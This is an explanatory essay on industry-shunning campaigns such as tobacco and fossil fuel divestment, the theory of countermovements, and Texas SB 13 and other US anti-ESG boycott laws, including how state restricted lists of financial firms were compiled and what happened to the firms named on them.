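# Anti-ESG laws, tobacco counter-campaigns and the likely political response to shunning AI companies

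## Campaigns to shun an industry and why they provoke organized resistance

A delegitimization campaign is an organized effort to make an industry socially unacceptable, so that people stop joining or defending it. Campaigners seek exclusion, meaning that investors, banks, insurers, employers, customers or institutions refuse to deal with the industry. They have targeted tobacco companies, arms makers, gambling, firms that did business in South Africa under apartheid and, since about 2011, coal, oil and gas producers. Some now urge similar treatment for frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Targeted industries and their allies usually respond with counter-mobilization, which is organized action to defeat, deter or punish the campaign. In the United States, this has involved state treasuries, courts, elections and criminal law.

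### How shunning is supposed to work

*Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013), an Oxford University report that the environmental charity WWF-UK helped fund, argued that divestment campaigns put little direct financial pressure on companies to change. When one investor sells on principle, another usually buys, sometimes gladly if the price has dipped. The report put the assets of university endowments and public pension funds at $12 trillion, with 2–5% of that in fossil fuel shares. If they all divested completely, they would sell $240–600 billion of shares, plus about half as much again in debt. Real campaigns achieve far less. Over three decades, only about 80 funds and organizations, out of probably more than 1,000, had substantially divested from tobacco. If the fossil fuel campaign did equally well among funds of average size, investors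 would sell roughly $20–50 billion of shares over a period of years, in a sector where ExxonMobil alone was worth $407 billion in June 2013.

Ansar and colleagues thought that stigma mattered far more. Their reasoning is easiest to follow if one writes a company's value V as the cash C it expects in each future year t, multiplied by the probability p that the cash arrives, and discounted at a rate r:

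V = Σ pₜCₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

Stigma can change the right-hand side of the equation, while a sale by a principled investor leaves it almost the same. If investors come to expect a carbon tax and lower p from 0.9 to 0.8, the company's value falls by a ninth, even for investors who don't care about the climate. Stigma can also deter suppliers, recruits and customers, which raises costs or reduces C directly. Politicians prefer not to be associated with a stigmatized company, so it has fewer defenders and is more exposed to restrictive laws. The expectation of those laws lowers its value further. On this account, the political damage is more valuable to campaigners than the financial damage.

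The report's main evidence is that restrictive legislation followed in almost every campaign it reviewed. This evidence calls for some caution because these were well-known campaigns, and public disapproval can produce both divestment and legislation. Regulation can also prompt divestment. According to the report's chronology of tobacco, several US pension funds sold their holdings in the mid-1990s partly because the Food and Drug Administration had moved towards tighter regulation in 1994.

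Money is usually easy to replace, but loans are a partial exception because they come from a fairly small number of banks that tend to move together. Ansar and colleagues therefore advised campaigners to concentrate on large lenders. They expected the effect to be greatest for coal companies, whose shares trade less freely than those of the oil majors. Much of the later political fight has been over banks, roughly as one would expect from this analysis.

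### The tobacco and fossil fuel campaigns

Later campaigners studied the campaign against tobacco. From the 1970s, nonsmokers' rights groups pressed for smoke-free air. Kennedy, Gray and Ballweg (2021), in *Mobilizing to overcome tobacco industry interference in lawmaking*, describe two that are still active, Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights and Action on Smoking and Health. Health organizations such as the American Cancer Society gave up their tobacco shares in the 1980s, and Harvard announced in May 1990 that it had sold nearly $58 million of tobacco shares. In the mid-1990s, public pension funds began to follow, and Mississippi sued the companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. In the late 1990s, health advocates took up "denormalization", which *Responding to Food Industry Initiatives to Be "Part of the Solution"* explains as shifting attention from the smoker's judgment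 to the companies' misbehavior. Attitudes changed enormously, which *Changing the Story on Health and Racial Equity* credits to decades of fights over excise taxes and clean indoor air, adding that the rules themselves moved public beliefs further once in force. The companies survived, however, and Ansar and colleagues describe their cash flows as booming.

The fossil fuel campaign began among American college students around 2011 and went national in 2012, when the climate group 350.org took it up. Its founder, Bill McKibben, called for divestment in *Rolling Stone* that July, inspired by the campaign against apartheid. The group asked institutions to freeze new investment in fossil fuel companies immediately and to sell their existing holdings within five years. By October 2013 the campaign had attracted 41 institutions, according to Mongabay's *divestment campaign could cause considerable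 damage to fossil fuel industry* (2013). Ansar and colleagues thought it was entering the stage at which prominent universities join, which in earlier campaigns had opened the way for cities and, later, large pension funds. Harvard held out until September 2021. By then the largest banks and asset managers were also under pressure over their climate policies.

### Divestment, boycott and ESG

Participants in these disputes often use three terms as if they were interchangeable, and a good deal of law now turns on the differences.

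Divestment is the withdrawal or withholding of capital by owners who object to what a firm does. Selling because profits look poor is not divestment in this sense. A boycott is a refusal to do business with a target, usually to make it change, and people can join one without owning shares. ESG refers to environmental, social and governance factors considered in investment or business decisions. Considering these factors does not dictate the outcome. A bank weighing a thirty-year loan to a coastal refinery might look at flood risk, a possible carbon tax and the plant's safety record, and then lend anyway at a higher rate.

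ESG investors may also keep their shares and use the votes. In May 2021 a small hedge fund, Engine No. 1, won three seats on ExxonMobil's board with the backing of some of the world's largest asset managers. The fund argued that the company had no credible plan for a lower-carbon economy. A divestment campaigner might consider this approach too timid.

In practice, financial and campaign-driven divestment overlap. If a pension fund sells its coal shares because it expects a carbon tax, the decision is financial, but a divestment campaign may have contributed to that expectation, and an outsider cannot easily tell which motive came first. Legislators who write an anti-ESG law, meaning any law that restricts or penalizes the use of ESG factors by public funds, financial firms or their advisers, have to draw a line between the two.

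### When opponents organize

Campaigns seldom attract organized opponents unless they are making progress. The sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg developed this point in a 1996 article, *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity*, which describes countermovements as networks of people and organizations that share a social movement's concerns but make competing claims on the state and compete for public attention. Simin Fadaee sets out their three conditions for a countermovement to arise in a chapter of Derichs and Fennert's *Women's Movements and Countermovements* (2014). The original movement must show signs of success, its goals must threaten some group's interests, and political allies must be available to help the opposition organize. Meyer and Staggenborg also thought opposition was more likely to last if its leaders could present the dispute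 as one about larger values. An oil company, for example, will win more voters by defending jobs and a way of life than by defending its profit margins.

Staggenborg returned to the theory in 2024 with *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict*. After the Supreme Court legalized abortion nationwide in 1973, opponents became the more energized side and stayed mobilized for almost fifty years, until the Court reversed itself in 2022. The reversal then galvanized supporters of abortion rights, who won ballot contests in Republican states such as Kansas and Ohio. Both sides had also been quick to claim defeat after a mixed ruling in 1992, evidently knowing that threat recruits supporters better than victory does.

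*Movement-Countermovement Dynamics and Mobilizing the Electorate* (2018), which examines Senate voting, argues that opposing voters mobilize when organizations on their side portray a movement's likely victory as a danger to them. A threat therefore needs someone to publicize it, and an industry can pay for that. This is one reason to be careful about applying lessons from the abortion conflict, where both sides had large popular followings. Even conflicts between citizens' groups can be lopsided. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* (2021), a study of 26 gun control and 29 gun rights groups between 1945 and 2015, found significant asymmetries where theorists had assumed rough balance. Industries start with money, staff and lawyers. Some of what industries and their allies do is also not a countermovement as Fadaee uses the term, which is only for opposition that would itself count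 as a social movement. A trade association's lobbying or a state treasurer's blacklist would not qualify, but the broader term "counter-mobilization" covers both.

*Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions* (Furuta and Bromley, 2025) lists 548 nonprofit organizations in 51 countries that oppose climate action, including 350 in the United States. In its data on more than 160 countries from 1990 to 2018, those with the strongest commitments to environmental protection had a 50% predicted probability of having at least one such group, against less than 20% for those with the weakest. This fits the idea that success provokes opposition. Two other results are awkward for the theory. Countries that depended more on oil income were less likely to have such a group, and right-wing or populist leadership made no detectable difference.

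Interests and allies may still matter. Furuta and Bromley left companies and government agencies out of their data, and an oil state whose ministers already protect the industry has little need for a think tank to do it. Their main test also treats a country with one group the same as a country with 350. When they counted groups instead, countries with higher greenhouse gas emissions per person sometimes had more of them. A national leader's ideology is a crude proxy for political allies, who in the United States are often in state government.

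Texas met all three conditions in 2021. The campaign was showing signs of success: large banks had begun to restrict lending for coal and Arctic drilling, and BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, had told chief executives in 2020 that climate risk was investment risk. The threatened interests were obvious in the country's largest oil-producing state, where oil and gas help fund the public schools. The industry had many allies, with friendly Republicans holding the governorship and both chambers of the legislature. In June the governor signed Senate Bill 13, which denies some public business to financial firms that shun fossil fuel companies. One case where a law passed is weak confirmation, because a proper test would also need places where the conditions held and nothing happened. The theory also doesn't predict what form opposition will take.

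### Legitimate interests and four kinds of response

An industry does nothing wrong merely by organizing against a campaign to shun it. It employs people, pays taxes and sells lawful products that customers want, and its critics may have their facts wrong or propose remedies out of proportion to the harm. The First Amendment protects a company's right to petition the government, just as it protects the campaigners' right. British American Tobacco reserves its "right to challenge regulation which is disproportionate". *The Limits of Corporate Social Responsibility* classes this statement as a technique of neutralization, roughly a way of deflecting blame. That may well be correct, but the company does have the right it claims.

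American law gives people and companies wide latitude to petition the government. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to a publicity campaign that railroads had financed against the trucking industry and passed off as the work of independent groups. But a lawful campaign can still be deceptive. The better objections to counter-mobilization concern concealment, false statements and coercion, and some of the responses below are much more open to these objections than others.

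*Social Studies of Science and denialism* quotes Wendell Potter, a former health insurance executive, who described tobacco as two industries, one that sells cigarettes and another that works full time to create public doubt and deal with legislators, allies and opponents. The second industry's work, in tobacco and elsewhere, takes four forms, each of which interferes with a different part of how shunning is supposed to succeed.

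Protecting the industry is the most conventional form of resistance. Companies lobby against restrictive bills, seek favorable ones and advertise their usefulness, which helps them keep political allies that stigma would otherwise drive away. The practice is older than the campaigns described above. Brulle and Aronczyk (2019), in *Environmental Countermovements*, trace it in the oil business to at least 1946, when the American Petroleum Institute started a $2 million goodwill campaign with 13 field offices and an annual "Oil Progress Week".

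Other efforts try to reduce the stigma by recruiting sympathetic users, workers or neighbors, whose complaints sound better than a company's. Tobacco companies had smokers' rights groups, and they also had a real grievance to work with. *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites?* notes that denormalization contributed to a stigma on people who still smoked. In the western United States, ranchers and miners who resented federal land rules contributed to what became the Wise Use movement. Brulle and Aronczyk cite an estimate that it grew from 200 member groups in 1988 to more than 1,500 in 1995. It is hard to tell from outside how independent such groups are. Some consist of people with a stake of their own, some are front groups that claim to be independent while an industry funds or directs them, and many are a mixture.

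Opponents can weaken a campaign by suing the critics who run it. The Wise Use movement frequently used strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs), which serve to silence critics through the burden of defending themselves, whatever the merits of the case. A company can benefit even if it loses, because an environmental group that spends its time and money on legal defense has less of both for campaigning.

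Punishing those who shun the industry targets the banks, insurers and fund managers that listened to campaigners, rather than the campaigners themselves. This directly discourages exclusion, because a bank that would otherwise lose little by dropping a coal company now has to weigh the gain in reputation against the loss of a whole state's business. The method suits an industry that has given up on being liked, because the threat works even if the industry is unpopular. It also lets elected officials act in public while the companies stay in the background. This may help the companies considerably, since Ansar and colleagues warned in 2013 that companies that play "hardball" with campaigners tend to make their own stigma worse.

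## How energy-boycott laws work

An energy-boycott law denies public money or contracts to firms that officials judge to be shunning fossil fuel companies. Texas passed the first one in 2021, according to *ESG Battlegrounds*, a survey of state legislation by the law firm Simpson Thacher. Other states then borrowed its wording, partly through a model bill.

Texas Senate Bill 13, *An Act relating to state contracts with and investments in certain companies*, requires six state funds to sell their shares in financial firms that the state has listed as boycotting energy companies. It also requires companies that sell to Texas public bodies to promise in writing that they do not boycott energy companies. Both requirements use the same definition of a boycott.

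### What counts as a boycott

Under SB 13, a company boycotts an energy company if it refuses to deal with it, ends business with it, or takes any other action "intended to penalize, inflict economic harm on, or limit commercial relations with" it. The action counts only if it is taken because of the energy company's fossil fuel business and "without an ordinary business purpose". The protected businesses include exploration, production, transportation, sale and "utilization". The last term covers gas-fired power stations and, read literally, would cover almost any firm that runs a delivery van.

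The law also protects a company only if it has not pledged to meet environmental standards beyond those in federal and state law. The legislature presumably wanted to stop banks from demanding such pledges. Taken literally, though, the clause would let a bank freely drop an oil company that has made one.

SB 13 also protects firms that do business with energy companies. A bank takes a risk if it refuses a maker of drilling equipment over who its customers are, and so does a fund that excludes a bank for lending to coal producers. Campaigners often move from targeting an industry to targeting its suppliers and lenders, and the law discourages firms from going along with them.

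### What happens to a boycotter

The comptroller, the state's elected chief financial officer, keeps the restricted list, which covers publicly traded financial firms. The comptroller may ask a firm to confirm in writing that it does not boycott energy companies. A firm that fails to do so within 60 days is legally presumed to be boycotting them.

Five of the six funds are pension systems, for state employees, teachers, municipal workers, county and district workers, and emergency services personnel. The sixth is the permanent school fund, an endowment for public schools. A fund that holds shares in a firm on the list must notify the firm, which then has 90 days to stop boycotting and come off the list. If the firm doesn't, the fund must normally sell at least half of its holding within 180 days of the notice and the rest within 360, and it may not buy more in the meantime.

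The law has several exceptions. A fund may keep shares that it owns indirectly, through mutual funds or private equity, but it must ask the managers to offer a version without the listed firms. It may stop selling if "clear and convincing evidence" shows a loss in value or a departure from its benchmark, and the law sets no minimum size for the loss. A fund may also disregard the requirements if it decides that they conflict with its fiduciary duty to manage the money in its members' interests. The law bars private suits, even by a retired teacher who thinks the sales are losing the fund money, and makes anyone who brings one pay the other side's legal costs.

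These sales should do little financial damage to a large bank, by Ansar and colleagues' reasoning, because another investor will buy the shares. The contract rule is a more direct threat because it can cost a firm revenue. It applies to counties, cities and schools as well as state agencies, according to the complaint in *ASBC v. Hegar* (2024), Democracy Forward's legal challenge to the law. A vendor with at least ten full-time employees must state in writing, for any contract worth $100,000 or more in public money, that it does not boycott energy companies and won't do so during the contract.

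The rule also covers companies outside finance, so a paving contractor or a software company has to sign even if no one suspects it of a boycott. Buchele (2022), a radio reporter, described how officials in the comptroller's office sought help from the consulting firm MSCI in identifying boycotters, then realized while negotiating the price that they might be breaking the law they were trying to carry out. Public bodies may omit the promise if it conflicts with their legal duties in issuing debt or managing funds, an exception that matters to the banks that underwrite municipal bonds.

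### The Israel template and the firearms law

Most of these provisions came from an earlier Texas law, House Bill 89 of 2017, the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to state contracts with and investments in companies* that boycott Israel. That law was a response to the international campaign for boycott, divestment and sanctions (BDS) against Israel. It had the same verbs ("penalize, inflict economic harm on, or limit commercial relations"), the same six funds, the same timetable for selling and the same bar on private suits. Long passages of SB 13 are identical except for the target. The thresholds of ten employees and $100,000 came from a 2019 amendment to the Israel law, according to a summary by Palestine Legal, a group that tracks such legislation.

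The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to contracts with and investments in companies*, SB 13 as first introduced, applied its investment ban to companies in general, as the 2017 Israel law did. The final version narrowed the ban to publicly traded financial firms. SB 13 also added the written confirmation and the presumption against firms that stay silent, neither of which was in the Israel law's procedure for compiling its list.

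The template suits energy less well than it suits Israel. A company that refuses to trade with a country is usually making a political decision, so the exception for ordinary business purposes will seldom be in dispute. But banks turn down energy companies for commercial reasons all the time, so SB 13 relies on the same brief exception to separate political refusals from many routine ones.

The Texas Legislature's companion law on firearms, Senate Bill 19 (*An Act relating to prohibited contracts with companies that discriminate*), deals with this problem more carefully. It has a contract rule with the same thresholds, but no list and no divestment. A company discriminates if it refuses or ends business with a gun company or firearm trade association "based solely on its status" as one. It may still refuse for a "traditional business reason" specific to that customer. A bank can therefore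 reject a gunmaker with poor accounts, but a policy against lending to any gunmaker would probably count as discrimination. Retailers may keep their policies against selling guns. A public body may waive the promise not to discriminate if it has only one possible supplier or receives no bid from a company able to sign.

SB 19 was also more divisive. It passed the Senate 19 to 12 and the House 86 to 60, while the final version of SB 13 passed the Senate 28 to 3 and the House 121 to 26.

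### A bank that stops lending to new coal mines

Suppose a large, publicly traded bank announces that it will no longer finance new coal mines. It expects electricity companies to keep closing coal plants, and it thinks many new mines would default. It still lends to mining companies for other purposes. Is it boycotting energy companies under SB 13?

The bank has ruled out only one kind of project, so it may not have refused to deal with any company. But it may have acted to "limit commercial relations". In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas found this phrase vague because it could mean ending existing business, declining new business or doing less business.

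The bank can also argue that it wanted to avoid losses, not to penalize anyone. However, the words about intent may apply only to "any action" and not to a refusal to deal. If so, a refusal would count even without hostile intent. The bank must also have acted "because" the company produces fossil fuels. It would answer that it acted because of default risk, and the comptroller could reply, also correctly, that the risk exists because the borrower mines coal.

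Whether a bank's policy counts as a boycott therefore depends mostly on the meaning of "ordinary business purpose", which the Texas Legislature left undefined. Avoiding bad loans is an ordinary purpose for a bank, and the bank would have little to worry about if it had turned down one heavily indebted mine. A blanket policy is harder to defend because it also excludes mines with excellent credit. The Texas House version of the bill had no exception for business purposes, but its test was whether an action was "solely or primarily" intended to do harm, which would have given some guidance about mixed motives. Under the enacted text, a bank that cites credit risk and has also made a public climate pledge can't tell which of the two will count.

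The comptroller doesn't have to accept the bank's explanation. The district court noted that the comptroller had listed firms that claimed ordinary business purposes, without explaining why their claims were unreliable. The comptroller's office did publish a rule of thumb for investment funds, according to Davis Polk's *Survey of state law restrictions on ESG*. The office found that most financial institutions offered fewer than ten funds that exclude oil and gas, and it treated a larger number as a sign that a firm had departed from ordinary business purposes in the industry. If "ordinary" means what most firms do, the first banks to stop financing coal mines take a greater risk than later ones, and a campaign that persuaded enough banks could make refusing to finance coal mines count as ordinary.

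Baker McKenzie's *Summary of Texas Government Code Chapter 809* raised the possibility that Texas politicians care less about coal than about oil and gas, but added that the law's wording still covers coal.

Arkansas's ESG Oversight Committee ruled on almost exactly this policy in 2024. It concluded that refusing to finance new coal mines or power plants discriminated against energy companies and had no ordinary business purpose, according to Davis Polk. The bank would have a better case in West Virginia, where the definition of a business purpose includes mitigating risk. Tennessee has no such exception, but its law concerns banks that refuse to finance companies that get at least half of their revenue from fossil fuels. The law might not apply to this bank, since it still lends to mining companies.

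A bank that wants to sell services to a Texas city must decide all of this before it signs the contract, and a cautious bank may drop its coal policy or forgo the contract. The law can therefore discourage exclusion even where the state would lose a dispute over the law's wording.

### The main variants

Thirty-six states enacted 143 bills for or against ESG from 2020 to 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Enacted state ESG legislation by trifecta status, 2020-2025*. Of the 23 states where Republicans held the governorship and both legislative chambers, 22 passed at least one law against ESG. Fourteen of them adopted anti-boycott laws, and 18 adopted rules on which factors managers of public money may consider.

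Kentucky's 2022 law, which follows the Texas pattern, requires state funds to divest from companies on a list made by the state treasurer. But funds subject to such laws do not always divest. Kentucky's County Employees Retirement System decided that the requirements conflicted with its fiduciary duty and therefore did not apply to it. Oklahoma has a similar law, and Simpson Thacher reports that a public pension system there with more than $10 billion voted in August 2023 to use the exemption for financial loss and keep a listed asset manager.

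Under the West Virginia Code's *Restricted financial institutions* (2022), the state treasurer "is authorized", but not required, to disqualify a listed bank from bidding for the state's banking contracts, refuse to sign one with it, or require it to promise not to boycott. The law affects a bank's chance of handling the state's money but doesn't require pension funds to sell anything. This discretion makes it easier for the treasurer to avoid a costly exclusion but harder for a bank to predict how it will be treated.

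Kansas took a different approach in 2023, requiring managers of the state pension system's money to consider only financial factors. A manager who breaks the rule can owe three times the fees it received. Davis Polk distinguishes financial-factors rules, which govern how managers handle public money, from anti-boycott laws, which penalize a firm for its policies elsewhere, even policies unrelated to the service the state is buying. The Kansas rule would not affect the coal policy of a bank that manages no Kansas pension money.

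Financial-factors rules and energy-boycott laws can conflict. A financial-factors rule requires a pension fund to ignore politics and seek the best return, while an energy-boycott law may require it to sell its shares in a profitable bank because the bank won't finance coal. The exemptions for financial loss and fiduciary duty limit this conflict, but they also weaken the divestment order.

A smaller group of laws, the fair-access rules, restricts how banks treat private customers whether or not the state does business with them.

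### The sponsors' case and the critics' case

Texas has defended SB 13 mainly as economic self-protection. The Texas Attorney General's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) points out that the petroleum industry employs hundreds of thousands of Texans, and cites a trade association's figure of $26.3 billion for the industry's state and local taxes and state royalties. On this view, a state would be foolish to let its contracts and investments finance a boycott of an industry that supports its budget. These figures show that the industry is large, but not how much damage a boycott would do or whether SB 13 prevents it.

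Sponsors also object to financial firms that pursue policy goals with other people's money. In the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2021) of the firearms law, the sponsor complained that banks "hold our money" and use financial pressure against gun rights. This argument is strongest against an asset manager that applies its climate views to the savings of teachers who may not share them. It is weaker against a bank that declines to make a loan, and weaker still against a paving contractor. A financial-factors rule would answer much of the objection without penalizing anyone's conduct elsewhere.

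Defenders also argue more broadly that taxpayers may choose whom they pay. Judge James Ho, concurring in the Fifth Circuit's *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar* (2026), compared SB 13 with federal laws that attach nondiscrimination conditions to public funds and wrote that state officials are "allowed to boycott those who boycott others". Texas adds that the law leaves owners and employees free to criticize or boycott the industry as individuals.

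Critics answer that the law reaches well beyond purchasing decisions. The plaintiff in that case, an association of businesses that favor sustainable practices, argued that "any action" meant to penalize energy companies could include a speech or a protest march. A district judge agreed and blocked the law in February 2026, but the appeals court has allowed enforcement while it considers the case. Two of the association's members, Etho Capital and Sphere, each had a fund on the state's list, and both said they did not know how to get off it. The comptroller had publicly offered listed companies one way to get off, which was to leave associations that advocate sustainable investing. Leaving would not require a company to lend more to oil producers.

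## State lists of restricted financial firms

Texas, West Virginia, Oklahoma and Kentucky have each published a restricted list of financial firms under an energy-boycott law. The laws give the officials who compile the lists a lot of freedom in deciding whom to investigate and what evidence to use. The four lists are quite different, even though the laws define a boycott in similar terms.

### How a firm gets on and off a list

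*Fighting a Fossil Fuels Boycott* (Grubbs 2023), an article in the Texas comptroller's magazine, describes how the office compiled its list. In September 2021 staff began with thousands of publicly traded financial companies, which they narrowed using MSCI's ESG ratings and the membership of climate groups. Two of the groups were Climate Action 100+, whose members press large polluters to cut emissions, and the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, whose members pledge to bring their portfolios' emissions to net zero, usually by 2050.

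By February 2022 the staff had identified 19 firms it suspected of boycotting energy companies. In March Glenn Hegar, the comptroller at the time, asked all 19 to verify in writing that they were not doing so and to explain how their managers evaluated oil and gas investments. He later sent similar letters to about 160 other investment companies, according to Baker McKenzie.

Texas treats a firm's failure to reply as a sign of a boycott, so firms had good reason to respond. Bloomberg's *‘Hell no’: Finance firms tell Texas they don’t boycott energy* reported that twenty firms, including JPMorgan Chase and HSBC, had explicitly denied restricting business with energy companies. In August the Texas Comptroller (2022) put ten companies and nearly 350 individual investment funds on its list.

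A company can be on the list and still invest in oil and gas. BlackRock's executives had testified that it still invested in Texas energy companies, but Grubbs reports that it met the office's criteria partly because of its net-zero pledges and "adversarial rhetoric" about fossil fuels. Hegar was also under political pressure. According to The Texas Observer's *Right-Wing Protectionism is Costing Texas* (2022), Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick had written to him demanding that he list BlackRock, calling it the "worst offender".

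Once the comptroller publishes the list, the six state funds have 30 days to report which listed companies they hold. A company that changes its policies after its 90-day warning period ends cannot be removed until the comptroller next revises the list. The law requires a revision at least once a year, but 19 months passed between the revisions of November 2023 and June 2025.

West Virginia's treasurer must give a firm 45 days' written notice before listing it. *Anti-Fossil Fuel Policies Make Restricted Institutions Ineligible for State Banking Contracts*, from the State Treasurer's Office, describes the first round, in 2022. Staff reviewed the published environmental and social policies of institutions already authorized to hold the state's deposits or manage its short-term cash. Six received notices and had 30 days to dispute the finding. All six replied, and the treasurer, Riley Moore,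 listed five. He objected that their policies ruled out certain coal business categorically, without considering each company's finances. A listed firm can get off the list by showing that it has stopped all boycott activity.

Like Texas, Oklahoma and Kentucky list a firm first and then give it 90 days to change. Oklahoma may list a firm for not answering its questionnaire, according to the Oklahoma State Treasurer's *Restricted Financial Company List* (2024). The Kentucky treasurer's office said it had reviewed firms thoroughly, but its spokesman told S&P Global that he knew of no financial analysis of the effects of shifting away from the large US banks on its list.

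### Four different lists

| State | Firms named | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2022: BlackRock (removed 2025), BNP Paribas, Credit Suisse (removed 2023), Danske Bank, Jupiter, Nordea, Schroders, Svenska Handelsbanken, Swedbank, UBS. 2023: HSBC and five others | June 2025 |
| West Virginia | 2022: BlackRock, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo. 2024: Citigroup, HSBC, Northern Trust, TD Bank. 2025: Santander | November 2025 |
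| Oklahoma | 2023: Bank of America, BlackRock, Climate First Bank, JPMorgan Chase, State Street, Wells Fargo. 2024: Barclays | May 2024 |
| Kentucky | 2026: BlackRock, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, Climate First Bank, Danske Bank, HSBC, Nordea, Schroders, Svenska Handelsbanken, Swedbank | January 2026 |

In November 2023 the Texas Comptroller (2023) added five firms to its list and dropped Credit Suisse, which had merged into UBS. BlackRock's later removal left 14 companies. The West Virginia State Treasurer's Office's *Treasurer Pack Adds Santander Bank to Restricted Financial Institutions List* (2025) lists nine firms even after the addition, which suggests that one of the earlier names had been removed. Oklahoma's six names for 2023 are those that remained after a further review, as reported in the Oklahoma State Treasurer's *Financial Institutions Remain on Oklahoma Treasurer's List of Restricted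 Companies* (2023).

BlackRock was the only American company on the first Texas list, while every firm on West Virginia's first list was American. West Virginia considered only institutions that could already do business with its treasury, so a Nordic bank with no such business was never a candidate. That doesn't explain why West Virginia and Oklahoma listed JPMorgan and Texas did not. Kentucky listed JPMorgan in January 2023, and the bank told reporters it hoped "a deeper look at these facts" would lead the state to reconsider, according to Banking Dive. The bank was no longer on Kentucky's list by January 2026.

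Eight of the ten firms on the Kentucky State Treasurer's *Restricted Financial Institutions List* (2026) were also among the eleven on the Texas list in spring 2023, so Kentucky may have relied on the Texas research. But Kentucky still listed BlackRock seven months after Texas cleared the company. A firm that wants to satisfy every state has to persuade several officials who can disagree about the same conduct.

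The Texas and Oklahoma lists have also faced legal challenges. Oklahoma's supreme court ruled in April 2026 that the state's law was unconstitutional as applied to its public employees' pension system. Texas may enforce its law while the Fifth Circuit considers the state's appeal. Sarah Eckhardt, a Democrat, won the Texas comptroller's office on November 3 (Serrano, 2026, *Eckhardt, Huffines clash over Texas comptroller transition*) and will soon take over the state's list. The law would still require her to maintain a list, but it lets the comptroller decide what evidence to rely on, so the names could change considerably without new legislation.

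### Which firms changed course

U.S. Bancorp was the only institution that received a notice but avoided West Virginia's first list. It showed Moore that it had dropped its policies against financing coal mining, coal power and pipeline construction. Two more banks, BMO and Fifth Third, avoided the list in April 2024. According to NewsBusters' *4 More Anti-Energy, ESG-Activist Financial Institutions Banned by West Virginia*, Moore said BMO had removed an "offending policy" from its website after receiving his letter and had shown that it had revoked others. Tate reports in *Warned By Treasurer, 2 Banks Avoided List Of Restricted Institutions* that both banks had told Moore they were not shunning fossil fuel investments.

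Three of the twelve institutions that Moore warned in those two rounds therefore stayed off the list. He told the News and Sentinel (*W.Va. treasurer announces four more banks on restricted list*, 2024) that the law was "making a difference" and getting large institutions to think about their policies, but he acknowledged that the four banks on the original list had changed nothing. West Virginia is a small customer for JPMorgan, and it is not surprising that some banks would rather lose the state's business than change their policies.

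HSBC, one of the ten largest banks in the world, told Texas that it did not restrict business with energy companies, but later announced that it would not finance oil and gas projects approved from 2022 onward. The Texas Comptroller (2023) added it to the list that March. The threat of listing did not deter HSBC from adopting the policy.

Texas officials can point to BlackRock as their biggest success. When the Texas Comptroller (2025) removed the company from the state's list on June 3, the office cited its exit from the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, its partial withdrawal from Climate Action 100+ and a sharp cut in the number of its funds that prohibit oil and gas investments. Kerber (2025) wrote in *BlackRock removed from Texas boycott list after quitting climate groups* that the company won its removal "only with steep cuts to its climate ambitions".

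BlackRock stood to gain from being removed from the Texas list. Some Texas entities had withdrawn billions of dollars from the company, according to Bloomberg's *BlackRock Escapes Texas Oil-Boycott List After ESG Retreat* (2025), and its removal let state funds with more than $300 billion buy its shares, invest in its exchange-traded funds and hire it for advice again. Relations have continued to improve. In May 2026 its chief executive, Larry Fink, appeared with Governor Greg Abbott to announce a $30 million gift to train 12,000 Texans in electrical trades (Bernd, *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid*, 2026). BlackRock is also investing in the state's data centers and the gas plants that power them.

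Hegar took much of the credit for BlackRock's changes, which he described as "directly related to our listing process" in the Texas Comptroller's *Comptroller Glenn Hegar’s Statement Following Today’s Update to List of Financial Companies* (2025). He rejected the charge that his efforts had been "performative". He said the office had never set out to punish anyone and had always hoped that listed firms would change and come off the list.

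The list probably influenced BlackRock, but it is hard to say how much. Texas and ten other states had filed an antitrust suit against the company in November 2024 (Wilson 2026, *Texas Climate Investing Blacklist Stays on Ice*), which gave it a separate reason to leave climate alliances. Hegar himself observed that BlackRock was following many of its competitors. Its large American rivals had not been on the first Texas list, although a letter from the comptroller may have made some of them more cautious.

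His broader claims are weaker. In 2023 he listed among the "wins" of Texas and other states withdrawals from ESG funds and a fall in fund managers' votes for ESG proposals. But he also said that investments that shun fossil fuels had performed poorly, so investors might well have left for that reason alone. In 2025 he announced a "significant decline" in the number of boycotting funds, from 350 to 332, a drop of about 5%. By his own account, ESG funds had already been closing faster than new ones opened.

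### What the listed funds owned

*Economic Substance Behind Texas Political Anti-ESG Sanctions* (Rajgopal, Srivastava and Zhao, 2026) examines whether the funds on the Texas list were actually boycotting energy. It compares listed funds that invest in US shares and publish usable holdings data with unlisted funds of similar size. More than 60% of the listed funds had names with words suggesting an ESG focus, such as "sustainable" or "climate". Yet most of them largely tracked an index, with slightly less invested in energy and slightly more in technology.

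*Do Political Anti-ESG Sanctions Have Any Economic Substance?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives figures from an earlier version of the study. On average, the listed funds had 3.51% of their assets in energy and held 61.4% of the energy securities that the comparison funds held. Three large Texas public funds, including the teachers' pension system, had only 1.88% to 3.05% of their portfolios in energy before the ban. Buying more of the funds that Texas had told them to sell would have increased their exposure to energy.

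This is good evidence that the ban on funds did little for Texas energy companies. Despite the average, a few funds could still own no oil or gas shares, and these would fit the state's description much better.

Rajgopal and colleagues also looked for harm to the listed firms. The funds' risk-adjusted returns did not change noticeably compared with those of similar funds, and BlackRock's shares performed much like the rest of the financial sector in the three days around the announcement. BlackRock also took in more money than it lost during 2022. In the earlier summary, they concluded that the Texas law was "nothing more than political rhetoric". That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because a three-day share price test can't detect pensions that withdraw money over the following years or show whether executives will later change a policy to get the business back.

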